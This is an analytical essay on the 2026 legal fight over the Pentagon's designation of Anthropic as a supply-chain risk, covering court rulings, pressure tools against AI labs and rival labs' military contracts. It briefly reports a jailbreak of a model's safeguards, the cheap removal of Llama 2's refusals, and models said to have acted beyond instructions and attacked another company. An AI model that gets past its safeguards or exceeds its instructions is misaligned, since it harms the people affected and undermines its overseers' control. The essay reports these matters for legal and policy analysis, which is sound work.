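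The majority's argument starts from the fact that Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, which the company admits. If Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what a contract allows, Anthropic could train the next model to refuse work that the Pentagon believes it has paid for. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" in this way, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

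On this reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without sabotaging it or intending harm. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Section 4713 requires no "bad motive" on the supplier's part, the judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252 and still ruled for the Pentagon.

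The reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where Section 3252 has "an adversary". It also addresses the real problem that a model might refuse a legitimate task in a situation that neither its maker nor the Pentagon had foreseen. The majority called it "deeply sobering" that such refusals could cause military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

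But this reading has no obvious limit. Every major American lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so each "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. The Pentagon could then designate any lab with which it had a contract dispute. The law requires the Pentagon to find first that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but courts that defer to the secretary on national security may not examine that finding closely.

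The ruling also gives labs a reason not to train refusals into their models, though such refusals are one of the few safeguards that still work inside a classified network. According to the majority, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because it can build in such refusals. A lab that limits government use only through its contract gives the Pentagon less reason to fear the model itself, but also has less power to stop misuse.

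### The majority's answer on retaliation

The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. If the restrictions in Claude are themselves the risk, the Pentagon has a reason to exclude Anthropic that is unrelated to the company's criticism. The same judges had said in their April order that the company's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

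This is difficult to reconcile with Lin's finding, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same public quarrel. The best explanation may be that the courts were judging measures of different scope. Lin considered the designation together with a government-wide ban and an order to private contractors, as the government's lawyer had agreed she should. The Washington case concerned only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. Security concerns alone are a more plausible explanation for that narrower measure.

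The explanation does not entirely remove the conflict, because a decision with a sound legal basis can still be retaliation if officials would not have made it without the speech. The evidence that persuaded Lin, such as Michael's complaint about the press, is relevant to why the Pentagon used its power under either statute.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about what Section 4713 means, writing that it does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Henderson is a Republican appointee, like Katsas and Rao, so the judges did not divide by party.

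Her distinction fits the rest of the statutory list. A supplier that sabotages a product or maliciously adds a function does something its customer hasn't agreed to and probably doesn't know about. If the supplier discloses a restriction, the customer can test for it, plan around it or buy something else. "Manipulate" is therefore a strange word for Anthropic's conduct, because the Pentagon had known about the two restrictions since it began using Claude Gov.

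Katsas would presumably answer that disclosure doesn't help if the two sides read the restriction differently. Anthropic might in good faith enforce a ban on "mass surveillance" against a program that the Pentagon considered routine intelligence work. But this is a dispute over what a contract means, and the government has ordinary ways to deal with it, including not buying the next model.

### Where the two cases stand

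On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it. The Section 4713 designation applies in the meantime, but it does not exclude the company from the rest of the government.

Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided its case. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow that decision, and it would also hear any appeal from Lin's August ruling. If it found that Section 3252 covers Anthropic, or that the administration did not retaliate, the company would lose much of what it has won.

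### What the government may still do to a company that refuses

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. The Constitution bars an agency from ending a contract merely to punish protected speech, but an agency that wants broader terms can easily answer that the product no longer meets its needs. Courts will therefore rarely protect a lab that refuses from losing the government's business.

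Excluding a supplier from other companies' defense work is more serious because it affects customers who were willing to keep buying. Under Lin's ruling, Section 3252 does not allow this over an open dispute about contract terms, but under the Washington ruling, Section 4713 does, at least when the supplier builds restrictions into its product. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation, so Anthropic remains excluded.

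The administration has not persuaded either court that it can go further and cut a company off from private business unrelated to defense. It conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. Lin also blocked the order to every federal agency, because the administration had used it to punish speech and had given Anthropic no chance to object. These parts of her ruling matter most to a frontier lab, because most labs could more easily survive losing the Pentagon than losing every customer that does business with it.

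### A quiet refusal and a public one

Suppose two labs reject the "all lawful uses" term for the same reasons. One explains itself only to the Pentagon's negotiators, while the other also publishes a statement and its chief executive gives interviews. The administration then bans both labs from the whole government and tells military contractors to stop dealing with them.

The outspoken lab could bring the kind of retaliation claim Anthropic brought in San Francisco. Courts clearly protect its speech, and if officials attacked it for that speech, it could quote their attacks in court. The quiet lab would have a weaker claim. Lin counted what Anthropic told the Pentagon in private as protected speech, but nearly all her evidence of motive concerned the company's public statements. The government could argue that it was reacting to the quiet lab's business decision.

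The lab that stayed quiet could still rely on Lin's other grounds. No statute authorizes a ban on all commercial dealings. Section 3252 doesn't cover an honest disagreement about terms, and the government must give an American company notice before taking away its right to compete for contracts. These arguments would probably defeat the broadest measures against either lab.

In Washington, it would matter little whether a lab had spoken in public. If the law depends on what a company does, a lab gains nothing by refusing quietly when it trains its models to refuse the same tasks. It might do even worse if it hid those refusals from the Pentagon as well as the public, because it could then no longer rely on Henderson's argument about honest suppliers.

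A more careful administration could leave either lab with a much weaker case. It could avoid insulting posts, send a notice, wait 30 days, have the correct official write the risk assessment, and limit the exclusion to Pentagon contracts under Section 4713. A court would then find it much harder to call the exclusion retaliation, even if officials privately wanted to punish the lab for what it had said. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order on national security grounds even though hostile talking points had accompanied it, and Lin distinguished that case partly because the order itself contained no retaliatory language.

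## How an administration can punish a company that refuses

Anthropic's lawsuits covered only some of the ways an administration can punish a company. Besides ordering it to work under the Defense Production Act, officials can cancel its contracts, investigate it, delay its permits, or frighten the businesses it depends on. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | Who controls it | How fast it works | Main legal limit | Known use against an AI lab |
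|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending contracts | Each agency, or the president | Same day | Can't be a punishment for protected speech | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Exclusion from contractors' work | The Pentagon and other agencies | Days, if the agency claims urgency | Written findings and, normally, 30 days' notice | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Pressure on investors and cloud providers | Any senior official | Same day | Officials can't coerce others into punishing speech | Anthropic, 2026, until a judge blocked it |
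| Export controls | Commerce Department | Hours | Constitutional claims, but little other court review | Anthropic, 2026, with no proven link to its refusal |
| Consumer-protection and antitrust investigations | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department | Months or years | The agency needs a court to enforce its demands | Industry-wide inquiry, 2026, with no proven link to a refusal |
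| Security clearances | The president and agencies | Same day | Courts rarely review individual decisions | None |
| Review of mergers and share sales | FTC, Justice Department, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Weeks or months | The government must sue to stop a merger | None |
| Power and data center permits | Mostly states and utilities, some federal agencies | Usually months | Permit laws and court review | None |
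| Visas | State Department and Department of Homeland Security | Weeks or months | Officials have wide discretion | None |

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion investment round in February 2026, it put its annual revenue at $14 billion, projected from recent sales. The agreement therefore accounted for at most about 0.7 percent of the company's annual revenue.

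The company expected to lose far more through its customers. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures took full effect, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. It estimated its total 2026 loss at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year, and about a seventh of the February run rate.

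Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking a judge for urgent help. Nobody can check the estimate against what happened, since Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures 27 days after Trump's post.

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly anyway. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that its annual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the Pentagon agreement would be worth about 0.15 percent of annual revenue, and a $2 billion loss about 3 percent. Anthropic therefore looks very able to bear punishment, but the full ban was in force for less than a month, so these figures don't show that the company could have survived it.

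Anthropic depended very little on its own sales to the government, and much more on customers that sold to the government. An administration can therefore hurt a lab more by threatening the companies that do business with the lab than by canceling the lab's contract. It can also punish a company less visibly by giving the next contract to a rival, as the former head of the telephone company Qwest claimed the government had done to his firm. Without officials' emails, a company would find it hard to prove that it lost the contract as punishment.

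### How an exclusion spreads through contractors

The Section 4713 exclusion, which the appeals court in Washington upheld, applies to anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other technology trade groups, describes canceled contracts and frozen partnerships. Some companies were unsure what to do about products they had already built with Claude's help.

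Suppose a company makes radar software for the Pentagon and accounting software for hospitals. The exclusion bars it from using Claude on the radar contract but not on the hospital software. Keeping Claude for the hospital software might require separate tools, training and checks for the two teams, and a mistake could put the company's Pentagon work at risk. The company may decide that it is cheaper to drop Claude everywhere. Anthropic would then lose the hospital software work too, even though the government had no power to order that.

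Contractors may also have to check whether products they buy from others use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to identify direct and indirect uses, and to review carefully what they certify when a customer asks whether they use Claude.

The administration has not used the broadest power in the same law. The defense secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence can each issue an order that covers all the purchasing they oversee, and can make agencies remove products already installed. They must first consult an interagency council, consider a list of security factors, and give the company 30 days to respond. These steps would slow the administration down, but all three officials answer to the president.

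### Investors and cloud providers

A frontier lab needs money and computing power before it can sell anything. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it the servers it runs on, and both do business with the military. If they had followed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic literally, the company could have lost much of its ability to run Claude for any customer.

I think this was the most dangerous of the measures, though legally the weakest. Amazon and Google had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and good reason to wait for a court. A smaller lab that rented servers from a company with no stake in it might have been cut off. The court in San Francisco found that worried investors had contacted Anthropic, so the post had some effect before anyone tried to enforce it.

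The main legal protection comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company to drop a client, but may not threaten the company to punish the client's speech. Hegseth made such a claim easier to prove by posting his demand on X. A lab would struggle to prove one if an official had quietly phoned an investor, especially if the investor did not want to discuss the call.

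### The export order that took Fable offline

On the evening of June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers: Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said disabling both models for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

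The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found the jailbreak. A cloud provider such as Amazon can therefore bring government pressure on a lab, even unintentionally.

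After two weeks, the Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos again, and it lifted the controls completely on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "future models", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

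The government's order to Anthropic about Fable was certainly federal pressure, but the evidence that it was punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms is weak. The government had a plausible security reason, and it also asked OpenAI, which had a new contract with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Anthropic got an order rather than a request, but that may be because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

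The episode matters mainly as an example of what a president could do. The order applied to the models Anthropic sold to everyone, so having many private customers did not protect the company. The 2018 export control law also exempts such orders from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lin had used to set aside the Section 3252 designation. A company could still argue that an order violated its constitutional rights, but it would first have to find out why the government had issued it. Anthropic got Fable back in 18 days by negotiating, while its case in Washington took more than six months.

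### Intel, Nvidia and AMD

Intel was one of several chip companies that made unusual deals with the administration in 2025. On August 7, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 percent in return for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel had already won under a 2022 law supporting American chipmaking. Trump stopped calling for Tan's resignation.

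Nvidia and AMD needed export licenses to sell certain AI chips to China. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In August both companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent.

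The legal basis for the 15 percent payments was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. But the chip companies had little reason to sue, since the licenses were worth more to them than the payments and a lawsuit would have put the licenses at risk.

None of these companies had refused to help with a misuse, so the deals aren't examples of retaliation. But they show that legal limits on the president protect a company only if it is willing to rely on them. Frontier labs mostly buy and run their chips in the United States, so they need licenses less than Nvidia does. A lab that built large data centers abroad would need them more, and Commerce could delay its chips while approving a rival's.

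### Investigations

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, links the inquiry to growing concern about AI systems acting beyond their instructions, and cites OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. The FTC can demand information, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

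No public evidence connects the FTC's inquiry to Anthropic's refusal, and recent accidents are enough to explain the inquiry, so it is not evidence that the administration has used the FTC to punish a lab. Still, an open investigation gives officials choices they could later abuse, such as which company to demand documents from first, what to ask for, and when to settle.

An investigation usually hurts a company slowly, by taking up its executives' time and worrying investors. If the investigation is retaliatory, the company can ask a judge to stop it. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. She found that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting about X, Elon Musk's social media platform.

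Antitrust law gives the administration more power over some labs than others. The Justice Department has won rulings against Google in two cases, one over search and the other over advertising technology. Both cases began before the dispute over military AI, and there's no sign that the administration has used them to influence Google's AI contracts. But administration officials decide whether to appeal, what remedies to seek and whether to settle, and Google's leaders would presumably consider those decisions before refusing a president.

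The FTC also opened an inquiry in 2024 into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A new antitrust case against one of those partnerships could threaten both a lab's funding and its computing power. But the case would take years, and the government would need evidence of harm to competition.

### Mergers, share sales, permits and visas

No administration is known to have used any of these punishments against a frontier lab for refusing a demand, but there are examples from other industries.

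The president's officials have the most influence over a company when it is waiting for their approval. In July 2025 the media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. At the time, Paramount was waiting for the Federal Communications Commission to approve its merger with Skydance. The agency approved it about three weeks later. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated.

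A lab that wanted to merge with another company would normally need to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait at least 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but they must go to court to stop the merger. A lab selling shares to the public for the first time would need the SEC to clear its registration statement. The SEC can't lawfully reject a complete and accurate statement because the president dislikes the company, but it could delay the sale with repeated questions until investors were less eager to buy.

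States and utilities make most decisions about power and land for data centers, which limits what a president can do. A federal agency can still interfere when a project needs its permission. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered Ørsted, a Danish energy company, to stop building a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. The department cited national security, among other concerns, and a judge let work resume a month later. Even a month's delay could be expensive for a lab racing to open a data center, but an administration that wants more AI infrastructure would also set back its own policy by causing one.

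Labs rely heavily on foreign researchers, so an administration can also put pressure on a lab through its employees' visas. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which allow companies to hire skilled foreign workers. The rule let the homeland security secretary exempt a whole company if its hiring was in the national interest. An official could exempt compliant labs and refuse to exempt a lab that criticized the administration, and that lab would have trouble proving the reason. An administration can also restrict what foreign employees do at work, as the Fable order did when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's own models.

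### The orders against law firms

The closest comparison with Anthropic is the set of executive orders Trump signed in March and April 2025 against several law firms that had employed or worked for his opponents. The orders suspended employees' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. In both cases, the administration pressured a business through its clients.

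Four firms sued:

- Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.
- WilmerHale and Jenner & Block, which had employed lawyers who investigated Russian interference in that election.
- Susman Godfrey, which had represented the voting machine company Dominion against Fox News.

The four law firms that challenged Trump's executive orders against them all won in the trial courts. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reports that nine other firms made deals, together promising hundreds of millions of dollars in free legal work for causes the administration supported. Trump withdrew an order he had already issued against one of them, Paul Weiss, after the firm pledged $40 million of work.

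The four victories are not final. In March 2026 the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind the next day without explaining why. Later that week it asked the appeals court in Washington to restore the orders. The court heard arguments in May, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026), and does not appear to have ruled since. The American Bar Association's separate lawsuit over the orders was still open in August.

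Settling did not necessarily end the pressure on law firms. Masnick (2026), a critic of the firms that settled, writes in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* that the deals have led to new conflict with Trump. He also cites the legal writer David Lat, who observes that large firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. This affects AI labs because a lab that wants to fight an order needs experienced lawyers. Anthropic hired WilmerHale, one of the four firms that had sued the administration.

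The comparison with the law firms is imperfect because they had not refused to sell the government anything. The orders punished them for their past clients and employees, so officials could not easily give an ordinary business reason for the punishment. When a lab rejects a contract term, officials can cite the rejection as a business reason, and the appeals court accepted that reason in Anthropic's case.

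The security clearance provisions may be the hardest part of the orders to challenge. The government argues that courts cannot tell the president how to handle clearances, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave decisions about individual clearances to the executive branch. If the appeals court accepts the government's argument, a president could respond to a lab's refusal by suspending its employees' clearances, and they would have to stop their classified work at once.

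In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend security clearances held by people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. Krebs left the company a week later, saying he wanted to fight the matter himself.

### Which labs are most exposed

If Google refused a demand over Gemini, its AI model, an administration could respond by putting pressure on another part of the company. Google sells cloud services to the government, has two antitrust cases to settle or appeal, and owns many businesses that federal agencies regulate. Anthropic has far less money to fight with, but it is less exposed to this kind of pressure because AI is its whole business.

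xAI belongs to SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars from launching satellites and astronauts for the government. In June 2025, when Trump fell out with Musk, who controls both companies, he wrote that the easiest way to save money was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. Trump never carried out the threat.

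This suggests that a company can be safer when the government depends heavily on it, even if the company also depends heavily on the government. Anthropic had some of this protection because the Pentagon was slow to replace Claude. But it had less than SpaceX, because several other labs could sell the Pentagon an AI model, while SpaceX's rockets had few replacements.

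## When another supplier agrees

Even if a lab refuses a demand and survives the punishment, its refusal can end up changing only whose model the government uses. Apple's refusal in 2016 did not keep the FBI out of Farook's phone, because an outside vendor sold the bureau a way in. In 2026, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. By May 1 the Pentagon had similar agreements with eight companies.

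### OpenAI's agreement

Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees on the afternoon of February 27 that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging. OpenAI announced the deal hours after the administration punished Anthropic. It told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

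OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. The published text lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it still has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left the same loophole as the word "unconstrained" in OpenAI's public principles. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on March 2 that bans deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and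 sloppy".

The new clause would apply if a Pentagon office used purchased phone records to list protest organizers. In one respect it is stricter than a ban on mass surveillance, because the office could not escape it by arguing that 300 names is too few to count as "mass". But it covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover Americans' messages that the Pentagon collects while watching a foreigner. It also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could cite to argue that it forbids nothing the law permits. It binds only the Pentagon, not the FBI or DHS.

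The weapons clause is weaker. It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon changed its policy, the clause might no longer forbid anything. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for its testing requirements, but the wording about human control has no date.

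Critics doubted from the start that the limits would bind the Pentagon. Hegseth had just refused to grant Anthropic similar ones, and Astral Codex Ten reports that observers suspected OpenAI's were weaker or even "completely toothless". The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" over the following week raised more doubts about how far the company would go along with the government. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that Altman's public commitment on weapons closely followed existing Pentagon policy. Judging by the published text, the surveillance clause probably forbids some things the law allows, but the weapons clause may not forbid any.

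OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It says it will provide the models only through the cloud, run and update its own filters, and have staff with security clearances involved in the work. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Anthropic could do almost none of this with the installed copies of Claude Gov. If the deployment works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has more practical power than Anthropic to notice and stop misuse, even though it accepted broader terms.

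That power may not last, because the president told national security agencies in a June memorandum to make sure no supplier can disable an AI system their missions depend on. OpenAI's right to end the contract would then matter mainly for future models, as it did for Anthropic.

### The other classified agreements

xAI had moved first. It accepted the "all lawful uses" term and signed a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems four days before Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model available there.

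Google agreed in late April, hours after more than 560 of its employees published a protest. According to a report by The Information, which Reuters relayed without being able to verify the terms, the contract provides that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google must also help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and it cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used in these ways without such oversight.

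On May 1 the Pentagon announced its agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limits. Oracle (2026) used nearly the same phrase in its own announcement.

The full contracts are not public. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the text of all eight and asked whether he had offered any of the companies narrower terms than he offered Anthropic. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard.

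The table compares the limits Anthropic wanted to keep with what is known of OpenAI's and Google's terms. No comparable text from xAI is public.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most lawful uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
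| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Refusals trained into the model, but no control over installed copies | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters | Google helps adjust its filters at the government's request |

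Google's wording is the loosest. It uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and on one reading it lets the Pentagon carry out mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it. Anthropic's two bans were simpler, and neither depended on what the law or Pentagon policy required.

### The arithmetic of several suppliers

Suppose that *n* labs could each do a job, and that each would refuse it with probability *p*, whatever the others did. The chance that all of them refuse is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.7 and there are four labs, that is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The government would find a willing supplier about three times in four, even though each lab would probably refuse.

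These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a lab is to refuse, but they show how strong each lab's commitment must be. For four labs to have an even chance of all refusing, each would have to refuse about 84 percent of the time. With eight labs, the figure rises to 92 percent.

Four is a reasonable estimate of the number of suppliers for work that needs the best models. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The May list is longer, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on it largely as cloud providers, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter.

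Three of those four labs accepted the Pentagon's terms, so 0.7 may be too high for this kind of demand. But they agreed to support lawful uses in general. A lab that accepted a broad contract might still refuse a specific request to build a list of the president's critics, if it knew about the request.

### How labs influence one another

Labs are more likely to refuse together than they would be if they decided independently, because their researchers know each other, move between companies and share many beliefs about what AI should not do. Suppose that half the time researchers strongly oppose a project and each lab refuses with probability 0.95, and the other half they oppose it only mildly and each lab refuses with probability 0.45. Each lab's average probability of refusing is still 0.7, but the chance that all four refuse is 43 percent, compared with 24 percent if they decided independently.

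Punishing one lab has the opposite effect. Suppose the first lab refuses with probability 0.7, but seeing it punished lowers the probability for each of the other three to 0.4. The probability that all four refuse would then be less than 5 percent. A president who punished one company could therefore gain more from its rivals' fear than from that company's own compliance.

Rivals' deals can also weaken the lab that refused. Warren cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. As Anthropic held out, its competitors could take more business and the Pentagon had less need to bring it back.

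### What slows a replacement

A rival willing to supply the government may not have a good enough model. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported in February that officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude and admitted that replacing Claude with it would be a challenge. By September Emil Michael, who had led the dispute with Anthropic and so was not neutral, said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The best model changes every few months, so a company can't rely on having it to sustain a long refusal.

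A new supplier also needs clearances and has to connect its model to the systems people use. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department had finished about two-thirds of the transition by June, MeriTalk reports, but the rest took until the autumn.

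Integration can matter more than the quality of the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where he could not build agents or connect a model to his email. A replacement without those connections would disappoint users even if the model were excellent.

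Most of this delay happens only once. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic, and that the department now wanted several. Within about nine weeks of excluding Anthropic, it went from having one supplier with a model on its classified networks to having agreements with eight companies. If OpenAI refused a demand in 2027, the Pentagon could probably move the work to Google or xAI much faster than it replaced Claude. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made the next lab's refusal less effective.

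### Models that no company can withhold

An administration might not need a willing lab. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or see how an agency uses them. An agency can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, often cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

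Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged by about three months on average, though the gap changes with each major release and may be wider on difficult work. If every frontier lab refused a task that only the newest models could do, that estimate suggests an agency could have a usable open-weight substitute within a few months. An agency could probably use existing open-weight models to search location records and read social media posts.

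Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust those models on classified networks, so American developers matter more. BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies* reports that Nvidia's May agreement includes its open Nemotron models, and DW describes Reflection as making open-source AI. If either company later objected to a use, the Pentagon could keep running the models it had already downloaded.

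Copies a closed lab has already installed have much the same effect. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after banning it. A contract can require the customer to delete a copy, but the lab would need a court or the customer's cooperation to enforce it.

The government could also train its own model. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific AI models on its supercomputers, which could be a start. But matching the frontier labs would still require billions of dollars, many more advanced chips, and researchers whom the labs pay far more than the civil service can. An administration in a hurry would do better to adapt an open-weight model with its own classified data. Government engineers would have to do that work, and some might refuse.

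### Whether labs could refuse together

If labs agreed in advance to refuse a certain job, the president could not turn from one to another. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to serve a customer can violate it.

The nearest precedent is a 1990 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. Private lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that this was an illegal boycott and that the First Amendment did not protect it, even though the lawyers were also trying to change government policy.

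Labs could reply that they wanted to prevent misuse, not raise their prices. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding racial equality. But those residents were mostly customers seeking civil rights, while the labs are competing sellers. A judge might suspect that a shared limit on military work also kept each lab from losing contracts to its rivals.

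Labs that agreed on a limit probably could not defend it just by showing that it was good for the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. It held that companies must defend a restraint by its effect on competition, and can't argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs would have a much stronger case if they agreed only to refuse work that was plainly a crime, since the law does not protect competition to commit crimes. But that agreement would not cover surveillance that is lawful or whose legality is disputed.

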